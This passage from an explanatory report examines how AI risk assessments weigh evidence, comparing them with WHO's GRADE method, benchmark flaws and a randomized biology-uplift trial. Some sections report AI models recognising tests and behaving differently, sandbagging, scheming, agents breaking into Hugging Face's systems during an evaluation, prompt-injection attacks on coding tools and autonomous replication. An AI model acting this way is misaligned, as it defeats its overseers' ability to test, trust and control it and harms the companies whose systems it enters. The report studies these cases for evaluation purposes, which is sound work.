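The animal rating was also open to dispute. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, which recommends exposure limits, had dismissed the two big rat studies before the review appeared, partly because chance could explain some of the tumours. Another team had also applied OHAT's bias tool to much of the same literature, but sharing a tool did not settle how much weight those two unusual experiments should get. *In Vivo Studies on Radiofrequency (100 kHz–300 GHz) Electromagnetic Field Exposure* (Pinto, Ardoino and colleagues, 2023) pooled 23 of its 27 animal studies and rated the evidence as low or inadequate for every tissue. Mevissen's team considered the experiments too different to pool and judged them individually.

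Some criticism of the project is weaker. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* objects that WHO's review of oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, excluded about 99.5% of the research. The paper also cites a bibliography in which 89% of 367 papers found significant effects. If the 99.5% counts everything the search turned up, it is unremarkable, since Li and colleagues also excluded 99.6% of their records, most of them because they did not answer the question. The 89% counts published results without accounting for their quality or for unpublished studies that found nothing.

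In March 2026, Ziegler, Lagorio and colleagues published *Near-field and far-field exposures to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and cancer risks*, a plan for an umbrella review, which will review the existing reviews of cancer in people. Two of the researchers had also worked on WHO's review of human studies, so the umbrella review won't be a fully independent check.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is how likely and severe that harm is in given circumstances. A shark in the sea is a hazard, but it poses no risk to someone on the beach. Similarly, a claim that an AI model could help somebody build a weapon only describes a hazard unless it includes an estimate of how often this would happen.

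IARC classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, but people often read its groups as a ranking of risk. In 2015 it put processed meat in Group 1 alongside tobacco, because the evidence that each causes cancer was sufficient. Eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. If 40 in every 1,000 people would otherwise develop it, about 47 would at that intake. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by roughly 15 to 30. IARC quoted estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

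"Probably carcinogenic" causes similar confusion. "Probably" refers to the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, not to the chance that an exposed person will get it. An agent in Group 2A could be more dangerous than one in Group 1 that experts have studied for longer.

The verdict on long working hours is more specific than IARC's, because it applies to 55 hours a week or more. But it does not establish that 54 hours are safe. "Inadequate evidence" for shorter weeks means that the reviewers could not tell whether they were harmful, and for people working 49–54 hours the interval for heart deaths runs from 18% fewer to 25% more. Individual workers also cannot learn much about their own chances from the verdict, because those also depend on their starting risk. With a relative risk of 1.17, a 10 in 1,000 chance of dying from heart disease over the next decade would become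 just under 12 in 1,000, and a 100 in 1,000 chance would become 117 in 1,000.

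## What evidence do AI assessments use, and how do they weigh it?

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, world leaders called for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. This led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. In July, a new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published its first assessment. Both groups rely on preprints (papers posted online before peer review), companies' reports on their own products, test scores, incidents and forecasts.

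### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and a team of over 30 wrote it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, to reviewers from industry and civil society, and to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The report covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

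The 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct mistakes about their own models, but they have an interest in how the report describes them. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a company cannot remove a finding but might get the wording softened.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* page summarizes the project's procedures, which include commitments to openness, transparency and "evidence-based evaluation". Writers are also asked to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. These are sound principles, but "evidence-based evaluation" could mean anything from a systematic search to a specialist's reading of familiar papers. The interim report of May 2024 was more specific about sources without peer review, listing signs of quality such as a clear account of methods and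 limitations, fair treatment of objections, and influence in the field. Influence is the weakest of these signs, since later research has contradicted many highly cited medical studies.

Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. WHO's panel on farm antibiotics faced a similar choice and decided to act, but told readers that its evidence was weak. Officials need to know how weak the evidence on AI is, because the case for acting early depends partly on that.

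### Forty experts and three months

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They first met in March and had about three months to produce a report on subjects from farming to cyberattacks. They met once in person and over 60 times online. The report has 386 references. The panel describes its schedule but not how members searched for studies, which kinds they accepted, or how sure they had to be before writing "may" or "evidence suggests".

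Maria Ressa, a journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, gives the nearest thing to an inclusion rule. She says in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that findings needed broad scientific consensus. This rule would exclude wild claims, but it could also exclude a good new study that few researchers have read. A consensus can also be wrong, as when WHO's COVID-19 advisers agreed that the virus travelled in droplets.

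The report is also inconsistent about how certain some findings are. One passage refers to documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". A later passage reports that experts disagree about whether there was AI-enabled interference in recent elections. If the panel had used defined terms for its confidence, an editor could have caught the mismatch.

Conflicting studies get little appraisal. The panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that a country's institutions shape what AI does to jobs. That may be right, but the US figure covers only young workers, and the panel doesn't say whether the Danish data are limited in the same way. Reviewers using GRADE would look for such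 differences before accepting an explanation.

The panel also tends to report the largest effect a study found. Attackers tricked AI coding tools into running malicious commands in "up to" 84% of attempts, extra training made models "up to" 51% more persuasive, and a model shifted opposition voters by "up to" 25 percentage points in an experiment. The panel doesn't give a typical result or a confidence interval for any of these figures, so a reader can't tell whether they are typical.

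A minister who finds the same claim in both assessments should not treat them as independent sources for it. The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* several times, including on the evidence dilemma. Bengio leads both projects, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

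### Preprints and the age of the evidence

Ten of the 17 sources cited in the UN panel's discussion of how to measure AI are listed as preprints. Peer reviewers might have caught errors in some of them. But AI changes so fast that waiting for peer review also has a downside, which Iacono (2026) tried to measure in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*.

Iacono collected 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and tested at least one named AI model. For each study, Iacono calculated how long the newest named model it tested had been available when the study came out.

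| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Age of newest model, all 40 studies | Median 281 days (middle half 75 to 478) |
| Age in 25 journal articles | Median 395 days |
| Age in 14 preprints | Median 56 days |
| Age in one laboratory report | 49 days |
| Studies with a model family that already had a successor | 35 of 40 |
| Studies that identified the exact version of a model | 7 of 40 |
| Studies that clearly reran tests on a successor | 3 of 40 |

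In this sample, an assessment that accepted only journal articles would typically have covered models 11 months older than those in an assessment that accepted only preprints. The assessment's schedule adds to the delay. Suppose an article came out in late November 2025, just in time for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the newest model it covered was 395 days old. An official reading the report in October 2026 would be learning about a model released about two years earlier.

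A recent preprint can still contain old evidence. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest model tested in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

Iacono chose the studies for variety, without a fixed search, and nobody else screened or coded them. An AI model suggested many of the candidates, and the project took two days. The figures therefore cannot show how old the evidence is in AI research generally. But Iacono published the details of all 40 studies, so others can check the dates.

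How much the delay matters depends on the claim. A claim about what AI "can't do" could go out of date with a single release, while a finding about whether students trust AI might last for years. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% and its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the test conditions also differed. The UN panel writes that deception by AI models is "increasingly observed in practice", but it cites only a 2024 survey for this. That survey can show that models have deceived people, but not that they were doing so more often by 2026.

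### When the company writes the report

A system card may be the only public account of how a new model performed on dangerous tasks. According to the UN panel, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Companies also set the thresholds at which they consider a model too risky to release.

It is hard to know which way this biases the results. A company benefits from finding little risk when it wants to release a model, but it may also benefit from describing alarming abilities when it wants customers and investors. Reviewers of the malaria drug primaquine could work out the likely direction of bias and take it into account, but readers of a system card often can't.

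Selective reporting is another problem. Researchers could count the unpublished antidepressant trials only because the US drug regulator had the results. The panel reports that the law requires some disclosures from AI companies, but no regulator appears to have as full a record of their tests.

Outside evidence can make a company's claims more credible. The panel relies mostly on Anthropic's account of how its model Claude Mythos Preview found security flaws in widely used software, but it also cites Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and used the model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Each fix changed code that outsiders can inspect, so the number is better evidence than a score on Anthropic's own test. But it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the model and how much from extra effort by Mozilla's staff. The panel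 calls the increase 1,000%, although its figures give 1,300% to 2,000%, an error that a second reader might have caught.

### Faulty tests

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the panel. Scores this close to the maximum can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models may also have seen the answers in their training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

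Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check solutions to 500 problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that the audit found leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

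These two faults make high scores particularly hard to interpret. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might still score only 84%. A model that had memorized the published solutions could score higher. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the tests for failures because its models compete on them, but the finding about training data also undermines its own past scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since rated the benchmark "Flawed".

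Epoch AI also corrected its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The UN panel's report, published weeks later, states that the top score rose from 19% to 88% but does not mention the errors. Faulty problems are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

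Even a perfect benchmark may not measure what a government needs to know. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes another of the panel's briefs, reports that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. In some of those languages, people can also get around the safety protections more easily. The government of a country where few people speak English would therefore learn little from safety tests in English.

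### Models that recognize a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves safely during evaluation could therefore still behave dangerously with users.

In an invented example, a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize, but never in the 80% of tests it does recognize. Evaluators run 1,000 tests and see the action about 20 times, a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%. The 10% rate in real use is far outside that interval, and running more tests would not help because it would only narrow the interval around 2%.

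Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic or examine how a model reaches its answers. Some models write out their reasoning, though this text may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers have also trained programs to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity. The UN panel points out that outside evaluators can use this method on a company's private models only if the company gives them deeper access.

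### What an incident can show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the attack the subject of its first thematic brief, released in September as an "advance unedited version". In the panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory.

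The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat that uncertainty as reassuring. At its launch, Bengio likewise distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). This resembles the advice to WHO's panels to keep experts' observations separate from their conclusions.

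Saying the agents had a "goal" still requires interpretation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) and concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked. That could be described as a goal of the agents' own or as an extreme attempt to do well on the test. The break-in happened either way, but the two descriptions suggest different problems with how companies train agents.

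One incident is enough to prove that a type of harm can happen, but not to estimate how often it does. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, but these include only cases that somebody noticed and reported. If the number of entries doubled, AI might have become more dangerous, or more people might be using it, or journalists might be paying more attention. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how often people used the systems without harm. EU rules will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which should reduce the number of unreported cases but won't tell researchers how often the systems are used without harm.

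The cause of an incident can also be in dispute. The panel writes that flattering chatbots have been "linked" to deaths. The deaths are documented, but much of the evidence that chatbots contributed to them comes from lawsuits that courts have not yet decided.

### Forecasts that differ tenfold

Assessments use surveys and forecasts for questions about effects that have not happened yet. To describe possible futures, Bengio and colleagues used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records. The institute has since found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Comparing forecasts with benchmark results is a useful check, though a forecaster's accuracy about test scores may differ from their accuracy about jobs.

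The UN panel's economic forecasts vary widely depending on their assumptions. In conservative estimates, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In intermediate ones, it raises economic output by 5% to 7%, and in one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey with a median of 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030. The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as total productivity growth, which would include growth from other causes. A finance ministry that relied on the main text could considerably overestimate AI's effect.

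The survey also found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects within each scenario for AI progress. They would still disagree about these effects even if they all agreed on how capable AI would become, and a single average of their forecasts doesn't show this disagreement.

### How this compares with WHO before 2007

The UN panel works in some of the ways that drew criticism to WHO in 2007. It brings experts together to look for consensus, and readers cannot tell how the experts chose their studies. Even a long reference list doesn't show which studies they missed or left out.

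Neither AI assessment has an equivalent of the GRC. Outside reviewers comment on the *International AI Safety Report*, but its writers have full discretion over the content, and the UN panel's members have the same discretion over their report. Nobody can send either report back for an inadequate search for evidence.

Information about interests is also limited. Members of the UN panel promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, but its report does not list their financial interests. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose products the panel assesses. Disclosure of interests was also the weakest point of WHO's guidelines before the reform.

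AI assessors already do better in other respects than WHO did before its reforms. The UN panel gives sources for most of its specific claims, which most WHO guidelines did not. The *International AI Safety Report* goes through outside review, which WHO's expert committees had no time for. The UN panel also covers benefits as well as risks, and lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

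The AI assessments are also meant to avoid recommending policy, which should make weak evidence less dangerous, but the UN panel doesn't always avoid it. The panel writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and it names "the most urgent governance shift required". At WHO, wording like this could make the report a guideline, and its authors would then have to show how they searched for the evidence and how certain it is.

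## Can GRADE rate claims about future AI hazards?

GRADE would give AI assessors defined terms for stating their confidence, which the UN panel's report lacks. But its developers designed it to rate estimated effects, such as the 17% fall in child deaths with bed nets, for a defined population, intervention, comparator and outcome.

GRADE rates the certainty of an estimated effect, and reviewers have no such estimate for the claim that future AI systems could help terrorists make biological weapons. Nobody can enrol terrorists in a study, and the AI systems do not exist yet. The comparator could be the internet, a textbook or today's AI, and the estimated effect would differ for each. As far as anyone knows, the outcome has never happened.

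Most claims in AI assessments are less speculative. How much of GRADE applies to them depends on whether they concern what can happen, how often it happens, what causes it, or what will happen in the future.

| Kind of claim | Example | What carries over from GRADE | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A model can break into a secure network | Risk of bias, as a check that the demonstration was genuine; indirectness, if the claim is about another setting | Starting level, inconsistency and imprecision, because failed attempts do not cancel a genuine success |
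| Frequency | A model deceives users in 2% of conversations | All five reasons for lowering a rating | Starting level, which assumes a comparison between groups |
| Causal effect | Access to a model makes people more likely to succeed at a task | The whole method | Nothing in principle, though the comparator can be hard to define |
| Forecast | AI will contribute to a major disease outbreak by 2030 | Ratings of the evidence behind the forecast | A rating of the forecast itself, because no study has observed the outcome |

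### What one demonstration can prove

If a model breaks into a secure network once, such a break-in is possible, even if 50 other attempts fail. Reviewers following GRADE would still lower the rating for inconsistency, because most attempts failed, and for imprecision, because only one succeeded, although neither matters when the claim is only that a break-in can happen.

They would still need to check that the demonstration was genuine. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a high score reflects a real capability from whether that capability carries over to the setting where people will use the model. Doubts about the score resemble risk of bias. For example, an AI agent might have found the answers online or exploited a fault in the scoring, and evaluators who look only at final scores could miss this. Doubts about whether the capability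 carries over resemble indirectness.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and one success does not establish that. For example, a program that guesses four-digit codes at random will open a lock once in 10,000 attempts on average, so it can succeed without being capable in this sense. A demonstration also reveals little about when a system will attempt a task, or whether the circumstances would allow it to do harm, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

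It is much harder to show that a model can't do something. Suppose a model would succeed in 1% of attempts at a dangerous task. Evaluators who run the task 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If 1,000 people then each used the model to try the task once, about ten would succeed. Evaluators may also have missed a better way of prompting the model. Some models have done worse in tests than elsewhere, deliberately or not, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "sandbagging". For some weapons-related abilities, a realistic test would be dangerous.

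*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all warned they could not rule out some harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. This makes sense if the test is sound, but a model that had memorized the answers would score above its real ability. Gaps in testing also leave the upper limit uncertain, but that uncertainty is not evidence that a model has a dangerous hidden capability.

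### How often does it happen?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It argues that researchers can't judge the size of the risk without measuring how likely the behaviour is and whether it recurs. One alarming transcript may reflect a lasting tendency or only random variation under unusual circumstances. Models also don't do everything they are capable of, so one that could explain how to make a weapon may still refuse.

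GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating work well for claims about how often an AI system does something. Reviewers can ask whether evaluators tested enough cases, whether the rate varied between tests, whether the prompts resembled real use, and whether researchers published only their most striking results.

GRADE's starting levels do not work for rates. Randomized trials start at high certainty because randomization makes two groups comparable, but a rate describes only one group. A representative sample of a million real conversations would be excellent evidence of how often a model deceives its users, yet it would start at low under GRADE's usual rule for non-randomized studies.

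### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Researchers can test claims about causal effects with the same kinds of study used in medicine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one example. By 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, and the team tested whether the models would help novices with practical laboratory work that could also have harmful uses.

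The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

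In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so access to AI could have cut the number of successes by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out an effect of the models, because the tasks proved much harder than the team had expected. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

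Other results favoured AI. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

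### Rating the trial for two different claims

The ratings below are this report's illustration, not Hong and colleagues' work. The ratings are based on the estimate of 1.42 and a threshold of no effect, so "helped" means any improvement, however small.

| | "Mid-2025 models helped these novices" | "Current models help malicious actors" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High (randomized trial) | High (randomized trial) |
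| Risk of bias | One level lower: the team chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates | One level lower, for the same reason |
| Inconsistency | No change: only one trial | No change: only one trial |
| Indirectness | No change | Two levels lower: different people, models and outcome |
| Imprecision | One level lower: the interval includes no effect | One level lower, for the same reason |
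| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
| **Certainty** | **Low** | **Very low** |

The design of the trial behind the claim about novices raises few concerns. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures, with 13 from one group and 12 from the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. However, the team registered its plans in advance and wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group, which left less room for a funder's interests to affect the main result.

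The estimate of 1.42 lacks some of this protection because the team had not planned the analysis. Alternative statistical models gave similar combined estimates, so a more lenient reviewer might ignore the lack of planning and rate the evidence as moderate. Imprecision is harder to dismiss because the interval extends well below the threshold of 1.

A panel that cared only about completing all three core tasks could not claim that AI helped, since slightly fewer people in the AI group succeeded. Nine people succeeded in total, so reviewers would probably lower the rating two levels for imprecision alone. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page allows lowering it three levels when a study is far smaller than it needs to be.

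The claim about malicious actors adds indirectness. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers in *Core GRADE 5* to compare the studies with each part of the PICO question. Here every part differs:

- **Population:** the participants were novices with no reason to persist beyond their pay. Someone planning an attack might have training, colleagues and a strong motive.
- **Intervention:** the models date from mid-2025, and users had only four hours of training with them. Models have since improved, and people have had more practice.
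- **Comparator:** the internet group had no AI at all. A real attacker without the latest model could still use an older one.
- **Outcome:** participants completed separate tasks in a laboratory that already had the equipment and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these, combine the steps and then cause harm.

*The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* treats indirectness as probably very serious when studies measure a substitute outcome in a different population, which supports lowering the rating by two levels. A perfect trial of the same design with 10,000 participants would provide high-certainty evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but only low-certainty evidence about attackers using current ones. The real trial already provided only low-certainty evidence about novices, so its rating for attackers falls to very low, the bottom of the scale.

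The rating does not show whether the mismatch makes the trial's result too high or too low. Better models and more determined users would make the real effect larger than the trial's, while the difficulty of setting up a laboratory would probably make it smaller. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what happens in the real world.

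### When the thing being tested changes

Medical reviewers have dealt with a similar problem. WHO recommended two antibody treatments for COVID-19 after trials in 2020 and 2021 found that they reduced deaths. When the Omicron variant took over, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized it much less well. Guyatt and colleagues describe how the panel decided that the old trials, whose patients had been infected with earlier variants, were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against both treatments.

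AI interventions change, sometimes within a single study. According to METR, companies launched four new leading models during the eight-week trial. In medicine, the most rigorous studies often test the oldest AI. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 reports for *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* and found that the typical randomized trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the typical preprint. The gap arose mainly because trials more often studied discontinued models, so researchers could reduce it by choosing newer ones.

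The WHO panel could use laboratory tests to predict how the treatments' effect would change. Benchmark scores might serve the same purpose for AI, and their rise suggests that newer models would help novices more. But scores are an uncertain guide to practical help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology tasks and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Reviewers would have no reason to lower their certainty in that estimate for imprecision. Yet it is less direct evidence about weapons than the laboratory trial, because answering biology questions is only a substitute for doing laboratory work.

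### Low certainty does not mean unlikely

A GRADE certainty rating describes how strong the evidence is, not how likely the event is. For example, there is excellent evidence that a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win. The evidence on whether a newly discovered mushroom is poisonous may be very weak, but the mushroom could still be poisonous. An official who reads "very low certainty that current models help malicious actors" may mistakenly conclude that they probably don't.

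GRADE's definitions make the same distinction. *Epidemiology, tumour characteristics, treatment and outcomes associated with spinal nerve sheath tumours* reproduces the GRADE Handbook's definition of low certainty, under which the true effect "may be substantially different" from the estimate, so it could be larger as well as smaller.

GRADE's recommended phrases can still mislead. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it if certainty is low, and its effects are "very uncertain" if certainty is very low. In everyday English, "AI may help attackers" sounds like an estimate of how likely this is, but under GRADE it would mean that the best estimate shows some help and the evidence is weak.

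The newer definition of certainty, as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, brings the two ideas closer together. In 2025, Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues kept this definition and simplified the terms around it. But having little confidence that an effect is above a threshold is different from being confident that it is below. Suppose a panel decides that AI help matters only if it makes success at least 1.5 times as likely. The trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 extends far on both sides of that threshold, so the trial is weak evidence either way.

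### Forecasts of a disease outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results and the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The outbreak could be accidental or deliberate, and need not involve AI. The group had 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this forecasting study in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

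The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, the 65 people who answered a second survey had a median of 0.2%. The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers in the first survey running from 0.005% to 1%. If the risk stayed the same each year, that range would mean anything from one such outbreak in 20,000 years to one in 100. A government would have good reason to prepare for a 1% risk, but the median alone would not show that many forecasters' answers were much lower or higher.

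GRADE cannot rate the 0.2% directly. The spread of answers measures disagreement between people, not chance variation in data, so it is not a confidence interval. It narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may just have moved towards the group.

Reviewers can examine a forecaster's record instead. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest with 16%, and virologists were furthest off with 40%. All three groups of forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models, which looks like a shared bias. But predicting an eight-week trial well does not show that someone can forecast an outbreak. The people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's.

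The survey also shows how evidence about a causal effect can inform a forecast. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore judged that a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. Reviewers could rate the evidence for the fivefold effect, but the inference from it to a doubled risk would still be opinion.

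### Is the mismatch only one of degree?

A defender of GRADE could reply that none of these difficulties is new. Its users already rate mathematical models and harmful exposures, and they have adapted it to other claims that are not about a treatment's effect. The COSMIN group, for example, modified it to rate how well questionnaires and other health measures work. *The Brief negative Symptom Scale (BNSS)* describes how reviewers start with a high rating for that evidence and lower it for bias, inconsistency, imprecision or indirectness. AI assessors could do the same for claims about frequency. Core GRADE already lets reviewers rate evidence without a comparison group as high certainty for some injuries, such as those from colonoscopy.

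On this view, tests of current models are indirect evidence about future ones, just as trials in adults are indirect evidence about children. Guyatt and colleagues warn that panels sometimes say there is "no evidence" when they have only failed to consider indirect evidence. They argue that even very low-certainty evidence is better than none. Anyone who predicts the effects of future AI from current tests is relying on indirect evidence, and reviewers using GRADE at least have to acknowledge this.

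This argument is strong when applied to claims about causal effects, but it overlooks why doctors can often extrapolate safely. Guyatt and colleagues note that a treatment's relative effect seldom differs much between groups of patients, so a mismatch between the patients studied and the patients treated often gives no reason to lower the rating. Researchers have established this over decades of trials, but they have no comparable record for successive AI models, and a new model may succeed at something all its predecessors failed to do. Without that record, reviewers have to reason about how the system works, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure.

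Every claim might also end up with the same rating. *Effect of Ghrelin on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of experiments on rats and mice, lowered all the evidence by one level for indirectness by default. If AI assessors lowered every claim about future systems by two levels by default, even a perfect trial could be rated no higher than low, and most other evidence would be rated very low. An official could not tell from the ratings whether a claim was based on a careful trial of last year's models or a handful of anecdotes.

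The argument from degree is weakest for existence claims and forecasts. A genuine break-in by AI agents does not become doubtful because most attempts failed, so lowering its rating for inconsistency would be an error, not just a strict judgement. For a forecast, a rating of "very low" would be accurate but would leave out the probability the official asked for.

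## Should AI assessments adopt formal evidence grading, and in what form?

Two research teams have tried to grade AI evidence by fixed rules. One devised a scale for studies of whether people could lose control of AI systems, and the other adapted GRADE for a review of how AI systems divide up their work. Neither team gave any claim the top rating on its scale.

### Nineteen studies of loss of control

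Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They used published accounts of how this could happen to identify eight properties that would make a system harder to control. They then rated 19 studies of whether AI systems have these properties, making 25 assessments in all because some studies covered several properties.

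Three members of the team scored each assessment on three criteria:

- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure. A model that seems to know it is being tested may only have memorized the test.
- **Content validity:** whether the test covers all the important parts of the property.
- **External validity:** whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

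Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", as decided by the majority. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". If there were none and at least two scores were "reasonable", the property's label was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the study's findings. Otherwise it was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

The team then combined the studies of each property. One strong study was enough for a "highly" rating, but only if no usable study pointed the other way. The team rated a property "speculative" if the evidence was split about evenly. It also estimated how the ratings would change with stricter or more lenient raters.

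| Property | Assessments | Rating | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: copying itself to other computers | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
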